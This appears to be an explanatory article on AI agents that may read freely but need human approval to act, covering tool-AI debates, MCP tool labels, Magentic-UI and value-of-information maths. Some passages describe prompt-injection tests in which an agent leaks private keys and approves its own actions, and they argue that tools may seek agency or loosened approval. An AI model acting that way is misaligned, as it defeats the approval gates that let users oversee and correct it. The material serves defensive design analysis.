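# AI agents that read freely but need human approval to act

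## What does it mean for an agent to read freely and ask before it acts?

An AI agent is a software system that works through a task in steps. It usually runs on a large language model, a program that has learned to produce text from huge amounts of existing text. The agent picks a step, carries it out with a tool and uses the result to pick the next one. *Trustworthy agents in practice*, by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes this as a loop that runs until the task is done or the agent needs a human. *Sapien* (2026), a paper on policing agents, separates tools that gather information, such as reading an email, from tools that change something, such as making a bank transfer. Some agents are allowed to use the first kind freely but must get a person's permission before they change anything that matters. In Anthropic's example, a user lets Claude read a calendar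 at any time but wants to approve each invitation before Claude sends it.

*Read-only gathering* means searching, querying and opening documents with no intention of changing anything outside the agent. A *consequential action* is a step that is costly, affects other people or is hard to undo. NIST, the US standards agency, uses a broader category in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), which concerns agents that can make "persistent changes outside of the AI agent system itself". That wording covers a saved draft as well as a wire transfer. An *experiment* is a deliberate change to a system, made to see what happens. Most physical experiments are consequential actions, so a rule that holds back an agent's actions also holds back some of its learning.

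The *approval gate* is the point at which the agent must stop until a human says yes or no. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) rank agents on five levels by the user's role, from operator at the lowest to observer at the highest. The gate belongs to level four, where the user is an approver, involved only to sign off on consequential actions. They treat the level as the developer's choice, separate from the model's capability. The same model could therefore run with a gate, without one, or without any tools. A model without tools is a *question-answering system*, which replies to what it is given and gathers nothing itself. Older texts call it an oracle or a tool AI.

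### One run, three ways

The following case is invented, but its first half resembles what existing systems do. *From AI for Science to Agentic Science* (2025), a survey of AI in research, describes a system called Robin that did its own background research and proposed treating an eye disease with ripasudil, a drug nobody had linked to that disease.

A scientist finds that a batch of cells has died and asks an agent why. The agent may search the literature and query the laboratory's records, but it needs her approval to order anything or use up any material.

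The agent searches papers on sudden death in this type of cell and lists five possible causes: a fault in the incubator, a bacterial infection, a badly mixed growth medium, a bad lot of serum (a blood product that feeds the cells), and damage to the frozen vial from which the laboratory grew the batch. The incubator's log shows a steady 37 degrees all weekend, and other flasks on the same shelf survived, so the incubator is probably not the cause. The agent then looks up what the surviving flasks had in common with the dead ones. Both got medium from the same bottle, which rules out the medium. Microscope pictures from Saturday show no bacteria.

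That leaves the serum and the vial as possible causes. The dead flasks were the only ones on the new lot of serum, and also the only ones that came from cells frozen in March, so no further query to the laboratory's database can separate the two explanations.

So the agent proposes thawing another March vial, splitting the cells, feeding half of them the old serum and half the new, and waiting three days. If only the cells on the new serum die, the serum is at fault. If both halves die, the agent will suspect the March freeze, and if both live, it will have to look for other causes. The experiment would use up the last March vial in the freezer.

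At this point the run pauses for the scientist's decision. She may approve, or she may refuse because of something that is in no database, such as a promise to give that vial to a colleague. If she refuses, the agent can go back to reading, perhaps to find out whether other customers have complained about the same lot of serum, and return with a cheaper proposal.

Without tools, the question-answering system can still produce much the same five causes from its training and recommend that the scientist check the incubator log. She checks it, types in what she found and asks again. She could in principle reach the same two causes this way, but each look-up takes her some minutes, she might copy the wrong column, and she may well give up before she thinks of comparing the dead flasks with the living ones. The lowest level that Feng and colleagues describe is somewhat similar, in that the user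 opens a browser and the agent suggests what to search for.

The agent without a gate arrives at the serum and the vial the same way as the gated one, then books the experiment itself. It has an answer by Thursday and nobody has spent time on approvals, but the colleague has lost a vial. This agent can also use Thursday's result to choose another experiment and start it immediately, whereas a gated agent has to wait for the scientist to answer before each experiment.

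### Karnofsky's tool and its critics

People were arguing about these designs before the systems existed. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky was co-executive director of GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and people kept asking him about the Singularity Institute, a small non-profit concerned with machines far more intelligent than humans. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) explained why he would not recommend it, partly because the institute took for granted that such a machine would be an agent.

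Karnofsky's counterexample was Google Maps, which scores possible routes, shows the best one and leaves the driving to the user. He illustrated the difference with two short programs that both start by calculating which action would maximise some quantity, based on existing data. The tool then summarises the calculation for a human, while the agent executes the action. Because the calculation is a separate step in nearly all software, he saw no reason why a very intelligent program could not stop before acting, and he thought such a tool would be extraordinarily useful and much safer.

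Karnofsky also addressed the objection that a tool may need more information to score its options well, and that gathering information is itself something agents do. He replied that the tool takes its data as fixed, except perhaps for a small set of safe look-ups that its makers allow in advance, such as a Google query. If more data would help, the tool reports what it would collect and why, and people decide. As particular steps prove reliable, the makers can stop reviewing them one by one. This is nearly the compromise, in which an agent looks things up freely and needs approval for the rest, but less of it as experience grows.

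Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's best-known researcher, answered in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*. He thought that "just make suggestions" sounds safe only because it is stated in English, and that the problem would return once anyone tried to define a good suggestion mathematically. He pointed out that most software acts without asking, as when a car's fuel mix is adjusted without the driver's approval. He also doubted how much human approval helps. If an AI produces a DNA sequence and predicts that the resulting protein will cure cancer, nobody can check the prediction by looking at the sequence. Yudkowsky admitted that he had not managed to say precisely what is gained when a human approves an AI's suggestion. The scientist with the dead cells is in a much easier position, because she understands the proposed experiment completely. The value of requiring approval depends a good deal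 on which of these two cases is more common.

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, made a shorter argument in *Tools want to become agents*. Someone might ask a tool for the best plan to reach a goal with the resources at hand. Those resources include the tool itself, which is clever and fast, so for almost any goal the best plan includes "turn me into an agent AI with that goal" or something equivalent, such as arranging for people to consult the tool constantly and always follow its suggestions. A commenter objected that a program told to do one finite thing and stop would have no reason to build an agent that doesn't stop. Armstrong replied that the program can stop after printing its plan and the plan can still be bad.

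The argument applies only to a system that searches very widely over plans, including plans about itself, which Google Maps does not do. An agent that needs approval to act would more realistically make a series of sensible requests, first to skip approval for small purchases, then for routine tests. Karnofsky recommended loosening approval in this way, so the tool would hardly need to scheme to get it.

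No one in the dispute also established that a system that only answers questions, or oracle, has no effect on the world. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which revives the idea under the name "Scientist AI", concedes that answers affect the world through the people who act on them. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) goes further and counts an oracle as an agent whose only actions are text.

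### Gwern's two claims

The independent researcher Gwern Branwen made the fullest case against tool AIs in his 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. His two claims have quite different implications for the approval gate.

One is that agents are better at acting, and so will win customers. In his example, people want to be at their destination, and good advice about the route is a poor substitute. Requiring human approval also limits speed. If a supervisor accounts for half of the delay in a trading system's decisions, even infinitely fast software can only double the pace. That limit matters a lot in trading, but little in a laboratory where the cells take three days to grow and the scientist answers within the hour.

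There is some evidence of the commercial pull towards agents that act. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) classifies 177,436 publicly available agent tools and uses download counts to estimate what people do with them. Tools that modify something outside the agent rose from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. But download counts do not show whether a person approves each action, so this growth could have occurred with or without approval requirements. In *Quantifying AI’s Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a modelling exercise for the research organisation RAND, an economy with fully autonomous agents grows on average 3.8 percentage points a year faster than one with only assistive tools. The model assumes that the safety problems are solved, and it ties the tool economy to human population growth from the outset, so some gap was inevitable. It does not include agents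 that read freely but need permission to act.

Gwern also claims that agents know more, because they choose their own data. Most data points teach a learner little because it could already have predicted them, so a learner that can choose will pick the ones it is unsure about. This can greatly reduce the number of examples needed. In a toy problem Gwern cites, the number needed to reduce the error to ε falls from the order of 1/ε to the order of log(1/ε). The standard example is finding a threshold. Suppose a drug kills cells above some dose between 0 and 1, and we want to find that dose to within a thousandth. Testing random doses takes roughly a thousand tests. A learner that chooses its own doses tests the middle of the range, sees whether the cells die, and repeats the process on the half that contains the threshold. It needs ten tests, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024.

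Whether the approval requirement interferes with this depends on whether the agent can read the results or needs new experiments to get them. If the thousand results are already published, the agent makes ten look-ups without asking anyone. If each dose has to be tested on fresh cells, it must ask the scientist for approval ten times, unless she approves the whole series at once.

Gwern arranges the choices a system can make in layers, from those inside a computation to those in the physical world. The human approval requirement applies to surprisingly few of these choices.

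| What the system chooses | An example from Gwern | With an approval gate |
|---|---|---|
| Which parts of an input to dwell on, and for how long | Attention mechanisms in neural networks | The agent chooses |
| Which examples to train on, and how to build the network | Training on the hardest cases | Developers settle this before the agent goes to work |
| Which outside item to fetch next | Trawling Google Images for the most informative picture | The agent chooses |
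| Which simulated trial to run | AlphaGo playing Go against itself | The agent chooses, if computing is cheap |
| Which change to make in the world to see what follows | A robot arm that learns to grip by trying | The agent proposes and a human decides |

The AlphaGo row differs from Gwern, who counts the program's self-play as action in the outside environment. AlphaGo first learned from records of human games, and self-play then took it from professional to superhuman strength. Those self-play games are his most impressive case of learning by acting. But they took place inside a computer and used only computing time, so they would not have needed approval. Experiments that kill cells have no such simulator, or not yet a good enough one.

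Gwern has a simple proof that an agent never does worse than a tool, provided it has enough data to learn when not to act: it can always decline to act, which makes it a tool. By the same reasoning, an agent that needs approval to act falls somewhere between a question-answering system and a free agent, but the proof doesn't show how far it is from either. One of his examples hints that the first steps from tool toward free agent may matter most, though it would be rash to apply it to laboratories. In queueing theory, letting a customer look at two lines and join the shorter one dramatically reduces the longest expected wait, while letting them look at three or more adds little.

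Gwern makes a point about data from human experts that counts against this. Experts avoid the stupidest mistakes, so their records contain hardly any, and a system that learns only from those records doesn't learn about those mistakes. Choosing well among documents doesn't help if they all lack the same information. The agent in the cell run picked its queries cleverly and still got stuck, because nobody had ever given the old serum to the March cells.

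How much does an agent lose if it can choose what to read but needs approval to run experiments? Reading may also do harm, even when it seems harmless, as it did in the cell run. The search engine now has a record of what the laboratory is worried about, the queries took up time on a shared database, and any of the papers could have contained instructions planted for an AI to follow.

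## How do builders separate reading from acting?

In the cell run, it was obvious which steps were reading. Real agents need software that can identify those steps, usually before they happen. Many builders start from the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Developers download its main software kits nearly half a billion times a month, according to the July release post (Model Context Protocol, 2026). In MCP, a *server* is a program that offers tools, such as one for searching a mailbox and another for deleting messages. A *client* is the application that runs the agent. The client fetches the server's list of tools, the model picks one, and the client calls it and returns the result to the model.

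### Four labels

Since March 2025, server developers have been able to attach four yes-or-no labels to each tool. The definitions and defaults below come from the Model Context Protocol's programmer reference page *Class ToolAnnotations*, and the client behaviour comes from a post on the protocol's blog.

| Label | Meaning when true | Default if the author leaves it out | What a client can do when it is true |
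|---|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | The tool only reads and changes nothing | False | Skip the confirmation dialog |
| destructiveHint | The tool can destroy or overwrite things, and does not only add to them | True | Show a warning first |
| idempotentHint | Repeating the same call has no further effect | False | Retry safely after a failure |
| openWorldHint | The tool deals with an open-ended set of outside things, as web search does | True | Check the output for untrusted content |

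Marking a message as read is idempotent because doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Sending a message is not idempotent, since a client that retries after a network failure may send it twice. Both destructiveHint and idempotentHint matter mainly for tools that are not read-only.

The defaults treat unlabelled tools as potentially harmful, so a client that followed them strictly would ask for approval before calling an unlabelled tool that only tells the time. Such requests would be common. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) examined a random sample from the protocol's public directory, with 195 working servers and 2,766 tools, and found that 58.8% of the tools had no labels at all. Seventy-two servers had labels on every tool, and 122 had none. Clients vary in how strictly they apply the defaults. Strict ones take away much of an agent's freedom to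 read, while lenient ones may let an unlabelled tool delete data without approval.

Labels that are present may not be informative either. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) recorded the labels on 98,291 tools and found that one publisher had supplied 45% of the tools, each with all four labels filled in. That publisher seems to have used a template rather than choosing labels separately for each of its 44,227 tools. Most other servers that use labels vary them between tools, though coarsely.

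### What a label cannot guarantee

The word "hint" in the labels' names was a compromise. When the labels were first proposed, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked what a client could do with a label it had no reason to trust. Basil Hosmer, another participant, wanted clients to ignore all labels from untrusted servers. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the current specification, requires clients to treat labels as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, and each client decides which servers to trust. In practice, according to the Model Context Protocol blog, most clients trust whatever the user has installed.

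A label is a line in the description that the server sends, and the protocol can't check it against the code. A malicious server can set readOnlyHint to true on a tool that deletes files. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) points out that a description can also stop matching the code through neglect, for example when a programmer makes a search tool save each query and forgets to update the label.

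The protocol also makes the approval gate optional. Its specification recommends that a human always be able to refuse a tool call, but does not require this or prescribe a way of asking. A server can also pause in the middle of a call and ask the user to confirm. Until July 2026, this required keeping a connection open while the user decided. The current version removes that requirement, and Supabase, a database company, now plans to ask users to confirm queries that would delete data. *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026) estimates that about 90% of destructive tools have no confirmation on the server's side, which leaves the client as the only place where anyone might be asked. The estimate needed a large correction, because the program that searched the code had flagged only 54 of the 319 destructive tools that people found by hand in 40 projects. But leaving out any one of those projects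 keeps the estimate between 87% and 91%.

### Enforced limits

The Model Context Protocol blog advises builders who need a guarantee to use sandboxing or network controls, because labels don't enforce anything. These controls work even when the label is wrong or the agent is confused.

A read-only credential is a login that only allows queries, so the database rejects any attempt by the agent to delete a record. An MCP server can support this by listing only the tools that the login permits, so an agent with a read-only login need never see the deletion tool. A sandbox is an isolated computing environment where the agent can write files and run code without touching the user's own machine. Network rules control which outside addresses the agent can reach. A read-only login doesn't do this, so an agent with one may still be able to send what it reads to somebody else.

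The scientist with the dead cells could have set up her agent this way, with a query-only login to the laboratory's records, network access to the journals, and no login for the ordering system. It could then have done all the reading it did before, but it could not have ordered anything even if it tried.

These limits are coarse. If she lets the agent visit a supplier's website to read about serum lots, it can probably also submit an order form over the same connection. Blocking the site would also keep her from getting the information, so a person or a program has to check individual steps.

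### Magentic-UI and the uncertain click

Web browsing has this problem all the time, because the same mouse click can open a menu or buy a plane ticket. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic-UI*, describe a research prototype from Microsoft that deals with it through what they call an action guard. Its developers assign every type of action to one of three classes:

- *Always irreversible*, such as uploading a file. The user must approve it.
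- *Maybe irreversible*, such as clicking a button. A separate language model, acting as a judge, looks at the proposed action and decides whether the user must approve it.
- *Never irreversible*, such as scrolling down a page. It goes ahead.

For an ordinary click, a model judges whether the agent needs human approval. This avoids many needless requests, but the model can still ask when it doesn't need to or fail to ask when it should. Twelve people tried the system for an hour each, on tasks that included ordering a pizza, and six of them thought it unnecessary to approve adding an item to the basket. Several wanted to approve payments, and some also mentioned emails and subscriptions.

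This kind of judge may also be inconsistent. Cursor, a coding tool, similarly handles most actions with lists of permitted commands and sandboxing, and uses a model to review the rest. Its developers ran the same test cases repeatedly to find ones that the model sometimes allowed and sometimes blocked. They usually traced the inconsistency to vague instructions, which they could make more precise.

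Besides using the judge, Magentic-UI runs the agent inside sandboxes and gives it a fresh browser with none of the user's saved logins. If users list the websites the agent may visit, it must ask before opening any other, so even reading can require approval.

Mozannar and colleagues tested the system on 24 attacks of their own design, including fake update notices and web pages with instructions planted for an AI, and none succeeded against the default settings. With the protections switched off, the agent followed planted instructions to hand over private keys and, in one case, to log into its own control page and approve its own actions. An approval gate offers little protection if the agent can approve its own requests. The test doesn't show how much the action guard contributed, because the sandboxes and the clean browser were also protecting the user.

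### Which tools people install

Stein, at the UK AI Security Institute, measured the balance between reading and acting among public MCP tools. Stein sorts them into *perception* tools, which give access to data, *reasoning* tools, which analyse data or concepts, and *action* tools, which directly modify something outside the agent. Web search is perception, a calculator is reasoning, and editing a file or steering a drone is action.

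The tools came from GitHub, where programmers publish code, and from Smithery, a directory of MCP servers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 helped narrow 73,338 candidate servers to 19,388 and then classified their 177,436 tools. To check the classifications, fourteen people with advanced degrees in machine learning each labelled 100 tools. They agreed with the model's choice among the three classes 81% of the time.

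Half of the published tools only read, and 36% act. Downloads favor action tools, and the rise in these tools from 27% to 65% of use is calculated from downloads. But downloads are only a proxy for use, because they count installations, not how often agents call each tool. Stein had download figures for 3,854 of the servers and counted each installation as one use of every tool on the server. Someone who installs a mailbox server just to search old messages therefore also adds to the count for its deletion tool.

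Much of the growth came from general-purpose tools that operate a web browser or a whole computer. These count as action tools even if an agent uses them only to read, so the 65% is better evidence of what agents can do than of what they did.

Labelling tools is a less effective way to separate reading from acting as agents move from narrow tools to browsers. A developer can't accurately label a browser tool read-only, because it can also submit forms. The client must then either ask for approval every time the agent uses the browser, which stops the agent from reading freely, or never ask, which lets it act without approval. Builders therefore rely more on something like Magentic-UI's judge, which checks each action.

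### What agents do with them

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gets closer to actual behaviour because it counts individual tool calls. The company randomly sampled 998,481 calls made through its public API, the interface other companies use to build Claude into their own software. About 73% of the calls appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, and 0.8% appeared irreversible.

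On those figures, a gate that stopped only irreversible actions would interrupt an agent once every 125 calls on average, and would rarely interrupt its reading. That is encouraging for the compromise, but the average may not apply to other kinds of work. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, where programmers can often restore an earlier version of a file. Long coding sessions also contribute far more calls to the data than short tasks do. A laboratory agent that uses up samples could easily have a much higher share of irreversible actions.

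Claude classified its own calls. Anthropic checked the results against internal data where it could, but for privacy reasons its staff could not inspect the customer records. The checks showed that Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involved but sometimes saw human involvement where there was none, so the 73% is an upper bound. That figure also covers any apparent human involvement, which is a much looser category than approval of the particular call.

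Claude also judged each call without access to the whole session, so the study could miss harm that builds up over many steps that look harmless. Claude often could not tell real actions from simulated ones, and it could not see any later review by a customer's staff.

Claude scored the risk of each call from 1 (no consequences if something goes wrong) to 10 (possible substantial harm). Anthropic treats these scores as useful for comparing actions, not as precise measurements. Retrieving patients' medical records and showing them to the users who asked only involves reading, but its mean risk score was 4.4, higher than the 3.6 for deploying bug fixes and patches to live web applications.

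### Read-only, reversible and low-risk

A step can have one of these three properties without the others. The numbers in the table are Anthropic's mean risk scores, and the other entries are common-sense judgments.

| Step | Read-only? | Reversible? | Low-risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check the incubator's log | Yes | Nothing to undo | Yes |
| Show a patient's record to a user who asks | Yes | No, if it was the wrong person | No (4.4) |
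| Put a pizza in an online basket | No | Yes | Yes |
| Send a meeting reminder | No | No | Yes (1.7) |
| Put a bug fix on a live website | No | Usually | Less so (3.6) |
| Thaw the last March vial | No | No | Depends on who else needs it |

Looking up a patient's record is the hard case for a design that lets agents read freely. The lookup is read-only because it leaves the database unchanged, but if the wrong person sees the record, that can't be undone. An engineer can probably reverse a bug fix in minutes, though a bad one may lose customers' orders in the meantime. A meeting reminder can't be unsent, though sending one by mistake does little harm.

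MCP's labels do not match these distinctions very well. The nearest label to "irreversible" is destructiveHint, but a tool that sends email only adds a message and destroys nothing, so its author could honestly set that label to false. A client that warned users only about destructive tools would then send the email without warning. The official definition of a read-only tool rules out creating, updating or deleting data "in any system". Taken literally, that would exclude most web searches, because the search engine keeps a record of the query. The web's own rule for safe requests is less strict about such records.

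No label covers risk either, and a label on a single tool could hardly do so. The Model Context Protocol blog gives the example of a tool that searches emails, whose risk depends on what else the agent can do. If the agent can only report back to the mailbox's owner, the search is fairly harmless. If it can also write to strangers, it could send them private messages it finds. A project interest group is considering six proposals to change the labels, and ideas already put forward include marking secrets and unsafe output.

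## How much is lost when experiments must wait for approval?

An agent that needs approval for its experiments may get a result late or never. The loss depends on how much the result would have improved the decision that followed. Decision theorists measure this with the *value of information*, which is how much better we can expect a decision to turn out if we learn something before making it.

### What a result is worth

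To calculate the value of information, list the results that an inquiry could produce and find the best choice after each one. Average the payoffs of those choices, weighting each result by its probability. Then subtract the payoff we could expect from the best choice without the inquiry:

value of information = Σₖ P(eₖ) · maxₐ E[U(a) | eₖ] − maxₐ E[U(a)]

Here e₁, e₂ and so on are the possible results, P(eₖ) is the probability of result eₖ, a is a choice, U(a) is the payoff from that choice, and E stands for expected value. The cost of the inquiry is subtracted afterwards.

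Suppose two explanations are equally likely, and acting on the right one yields 100 while acting on the wrong one yields nothing. Without more information, the highest expected yield is 50. A perfect answer would raise it to 100, so the answer is worth 50, and no inquiry into the same question can be worth more. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* calls this limit the expected value of perfect information. Health economists use measures of this kind when they choose between policies.

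A result has no value for a decision it cannot change. If the scientist with the dead cells has already decided to throw out both the new serum and the March cells, the experiment on the last vial cannot help her decide, even if she is curious about the result.

### Good's theorem

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a proof that free information never lowers the expected payoff of a decision. According to *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024), the philosopher Frank Ramsey had already proved a similar result in an unpublished note, and the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson had published a related argument in 1931.

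The proof is short. Someone who decides without looking has to make one choice that covers every possible result. Someone who looks first can make a separate choice for each result. She could still make the same choice every time, which would give her exactly what she would have got without looking, so she cannot expect to do worse. She can expect to do better if at least one possible result would lead her to a better choice. In symbols, if f(a, k) is the probability of result eₖ multiplied by the expected payoff of choice a after that result, then

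Σₖ maxₐ f(a, k) ≥ maxₐ Σₖ f(a, k)

The left side is the expected payoff of looking first, and the right side is the expected payoff of choosing now. Gwern's proof that an agent never does worse than a tool has the same form.

The theorem is about averages. A particular look can still mislead, as when a usually reliable tipster is wrong about a horse.

Good counted consulting an existing record as an observation. His theorem therefore supports letting agents read freely if reading meets its conditions. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, set out the two that matter most here. Looking must take no money or time and forgo no opportunities, and it must not affect anything that the success of the later choice depends on. The experiment on the last March vial clearly fails the first condition. Checking the incubator's log very nearly meets both, but a thousand database queries cost money, and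 a supplier who notices a buyer's searches might raise his prices.

The decision maker must also use the rules of probability to revise her beliefs in light of what she finds, and then make the best choice given those beliefs. If she knows that she tends to panic at bad news, she may be better off not looking.

Knowing the answer must not spoil the outcome either. Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes a reader who would enjoy a crime novel more than a biography, but only if she doesn't know who the villain is, so a free plot summary would make her worse off. Similarly, a laboratory scientist who has to judge by eye which flasks look healthy should not find out beforehand which ones got the new serum, because her expectations could affect her judgment.

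Ahmed and Salow also have a stranger counterexample. A clock has one hand and no markings, and the hand can point in 60 directions, numbered 0 to 59. A glance narrows its position to three neighbouring numbers. If the hand is at 53, the glance leaves 52, 53 and 54, two of which are even. Someone who has glanced at the clock therefore gives "even" a two-thirds chance, buys a bet on it that costs 60 cents and pays a dollar, and loses. If the hand is at an even number, she loses a bet on "odd" in the same way. Someone who doesn't look gives each bet a one-half chance of winning and declines both.

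If she knew that her glance had given her the range 52 to 54, she could work out that the hand must be at 53. Ahmed and Salow answer that she can't tell exactly which range it has given her, and philosophers disagree about whether evidence can be inexact in this way. The case is contrived, but blurred microscope pictures and vague log entries may leave an agent in a similar position.

The theorem is also limited, particularly for AI, because it measures success by the decision maker's own payoffs. If an agent wants something its user does not, better information may help the agent get it, and each document the agent reads could leave the user worse off.

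### An experiment that costs 5

Suppose the scientist has narrowed the explanations to the serum and the March freeze, each equally likely. Acting on the right explanation is worth 100 to her and acting on the wrong one is worth nothing, so guessing gives her 50 on average. An experiment would identify the right explanation 95% of the time, but running it subtracts 5 from her payoff. If her agent has to ask first, she approves the request 90% of the time, and the delay then subtracts another 2. A refusal itself subtracts nothing.

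The agent reads before it asks for approval. Suppose its reading identifies the right explanation 80% of the time, with errors unrelated to those in the experiment. Reading alone then gives 80, a gain of 30 over guessing. An agent that needs no approval also runs the experiment and, if the two disagree, follows the experiment because it is more reliable. This gives 95 − 5 = 90, a gain of 40 over guessing.

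The gated agent gets 95 − 5 − 2 = 88 if the scientist approves. If she refuses, it falls back on its reading and gets 80. On average it gets 0.9 × 88 + 0.1 × 80 = 87.2, a gain of 37.2. The same calculation for worse and better reading gives the other rows of this table.

| Accuracy of reading | Gain from reading alone | Gain with gated experiments | Gain with free experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (uninformative) | 0 | 34.2 | 40 |
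| 80% | 30 | 37.2 | 40 |
| 97% | 47 | 47 | 47 |

In the last row, reading is right 97% of the time and the experiment 95%, so the experiment's result would never change the choice. Neither agent has a reason to run it.

The approval requirement lowers the agent's expected value by 5.8 in the first row, 2.8 in the second and nothing in the third. Waiting accounts for 1.8 of the loss in each of the first two rows, because a delay occurs 90% of the time and each delay means a loss of 2. The rest comes from refusals, which leave the agent with its fallback instead of the experiment. The fallback is worth 40 less than the experiment when reading is uninformative, but only 10 less when reading is 80% accurate. A gated agent's loss therefore depends largely on how much it can learn from the existing record.

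The example treats every refusal as a pure loss, but the scientist may be refusing because she is keeping the vial for her colleague. The approval requirement is worthwhile if the experiments she refuses would have done other damage worth, on average, at least 28 when reading is 80% accurate, or at least 58 when reading is uninformative.

A fixed penalty for delay is also too simple. *A value of information framework for assessing the trade-offs associated with uncertainty* (Hagiwara, Paoli and colleagues, 2022), a study of toxicity tests for chemicals, counts the harm done during the time needed to run a test, reach a decision and put it into effect. People may go on breathing or swallowing a harmful chemical throughout that time. In the study's two illustrative cases, how soon the results arrived strongly affected the value of a test, even when a faster test removed less of the uncertainty.

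Waiting for approval would add to that total. Three days of waiting would double the length of a three-day experiment on cells but would hardly matter for a two-year study in rats. Some experiments are not worth running, and a regulator would lose nothing by refusing them. For example, Hagiwara and colleagues cite an earlier analysis in which lifetime tests on rodents were not cost-effective for most chemicals.

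Losses build up when each experiment depends on the one before. If an agent needs five experiments in a row, and each has an independent 90% chance of approval, all five go ahead about 59% of the time (0.9⁵). In practice, the figure is probably higher, since a scientist who has approved the first four will usually want to see the fifth. She could approve the whole series at the start, but she would be agreeing to experiments whose details depend on results nobody has yet.

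### What observation cannot settle

For some questions, no amount of observation makes reading more accurate than a guess. Suppose a laboratory records whether two genes, A and B, are active in each of 100 cells:

| | B active | B inactive |
|---|---|---|
| A active | 40 | 10 |
| A inactive | 10 | 40 |

The genes are clearly related. Perhaps A is active in half of the cells and switches on B, so that B is active in 80% of those cells and 20% of the others. Or perhaps B switches on A, with the same percentages but the genes' roles swapped. Both explanations predict exactly these counts, so data from a million more cells would not help to choose between them. The two causal structures are *Markov equivalent*, meaning they differ in what causes what but fit the same observations.

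An experiment can distinguish them. If the laboratory silences A in every cell and A normally switches on B, the share of cells with B active falls from 50% to 20%. If B switches on A, the share stays at 50%. It would also stay at 50% if a third gene switched on both A and B, so a laboratory that cannot rule out a hidden common cause needs a second experiment that silences B.

Observation can do more when there are three or more variables. *Almost Optimal Intervention Sets for Causal Discovery* (Eberhardt, 2012) gives three structures that observation still cannot separate: X causes Y, which causes Z; Z causes Y, which causes X; and Y causes both X and Z. In each, X and Z are correlated, but not among cases with the same value of Y. One experiment that changes Y is enough to tell all three apart.

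X and Z show a different pattern when both cause Y. They are unrelated overall but correlated among cases with the same value of Y. Suppose a bad lot of serum and a damaged vial can each kill cells, and the laboratory assigns serum and vials independently. Among flasks whose cells died, those with good serum are more likely to have come from a damaged vial. *Two Optimal Strategies for Active Learning of Causal Models From Interventional Data* (Hauser and Bühlmann, 2012) restates a general rule from earlier work, that two structures are Markov equivalent exactly when they link the same pairs of variables and agree on every place where two unlinked causes share an effect.

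With some extra assumptions, observation can reveal the direction of causation even between two variables. Time order sometimes rules out one direction. If B became active only after A had, B did not switch on A, although a common cause remains possible. The shape of the random noise can also help. Suppose Y is twice X plus noise that is unrelated to X. If we predict Y from X with a straight line, the errors are unrelated to X, but if we predict X from Y, the errors depend on Y unless both X and the noise follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution. When the noise is non-Gaussian, we can therefore tell from the errors which variable is the cause. *Optimal Experiment Design for Causal Discovery from Fixed Number of Experiments* (Ghassami, Salehkaleybar and Kiyavash, 2017) cites further conditions under which observation alone is enough. An agent needs some reason to believe that such a condition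 holds before relying on it.

### How many experiments it takes

The number of experiments matters because each one may need a separate approval decision. *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary* (Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines, 2012) examines how many experiments it takes to find every causal relation among N variables, starting with no knowledge of the structure. If a laboratory can change many variables at once, each independently of the others, then ⌊log₂ N⌋ + 1 experiments (log₂ N rounded down, plus one) are always enough and, in the worst case, necessary. If it can change only one variable per experiment, it may need N − 1 experiments, even if it chooses each one based on earlier results.

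| Number of variables | Many changed at once | One changed at a time |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 19 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 999 |

So few experiments are enough because the laboratory can use binary numbers to choose which variables to change in each one. It gives every variable a different binary number. In the first experiment it changes every variable whose first digit is 1, in the second every variable whose second digit is 1, and so on. Any two variables differ in at least one digit, so in at least one experiment the laboratory changes one of them and leaves the other alone. That experiment shows whether the changed variable directly affects the other.

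If changing the first variable doesn't affect the second, the laboratory still has to find out whether the effect runs the other way or there is no link at all. It can observe both variables undisturbed, or change the second and leave the first alone. When the number of variables is a power of two, such as 16, these checks require one extra experiment in which nobody changes anything. A gated agent may be able to replace that experiment with reading. For 20 or 1,000 variables, the laboratory can fit all the checks into the experiments already planned by carefully choosing which variables to change in each.

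If each experiment has an independent 90% chance of approval, an agent that needs five experiments has a 59% chance of getting them all approved. That chance falls to 35% for ten experiments, 14% for 19, and practically zero for 999.

But changing many variables at once is often impractical. The shortest plan for 1,000 genes involves changing about 500 of them in a single experiment. Eberhardt and colleagues also give a formula for laboratories that can change only a limited number of variables at once. For 1,024 variables and at most 16 changes at a time, it gives 191 experiments.

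Their proofs also assume that the variables have no hidden common causes or feedback loops, that sample selection doesn't distort the results, and that each experiment has enough data to show exactly which variables are independent. Real experiments have noise, so a laboratory may have to repeat them. Eberhardt and colleagues conjecture that 2 log₂ N experiments are enough when hidden common causes are possible, or about 20 for 1,000 variables.

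Prior knowledge reduces the number of experiments needed, and an agent can gain some of it by reading. Observation reveals the direction of some links in most systems, but of none in the worst case, where every variable has a direct link to every other. Hauser and Bühlmann proved that, after perfect observation, the number of experiments needed in the worst case depends on the largest group of variables in which every pair has a link of unknown direction. If that group has ω members, log₂ ω experiments, rounded up, are enough. An agent that reads observational data on 1,000 genes and finds no such group larger than four can therefore finish with two experiments instead of ten, though it may have to change many genes in each.

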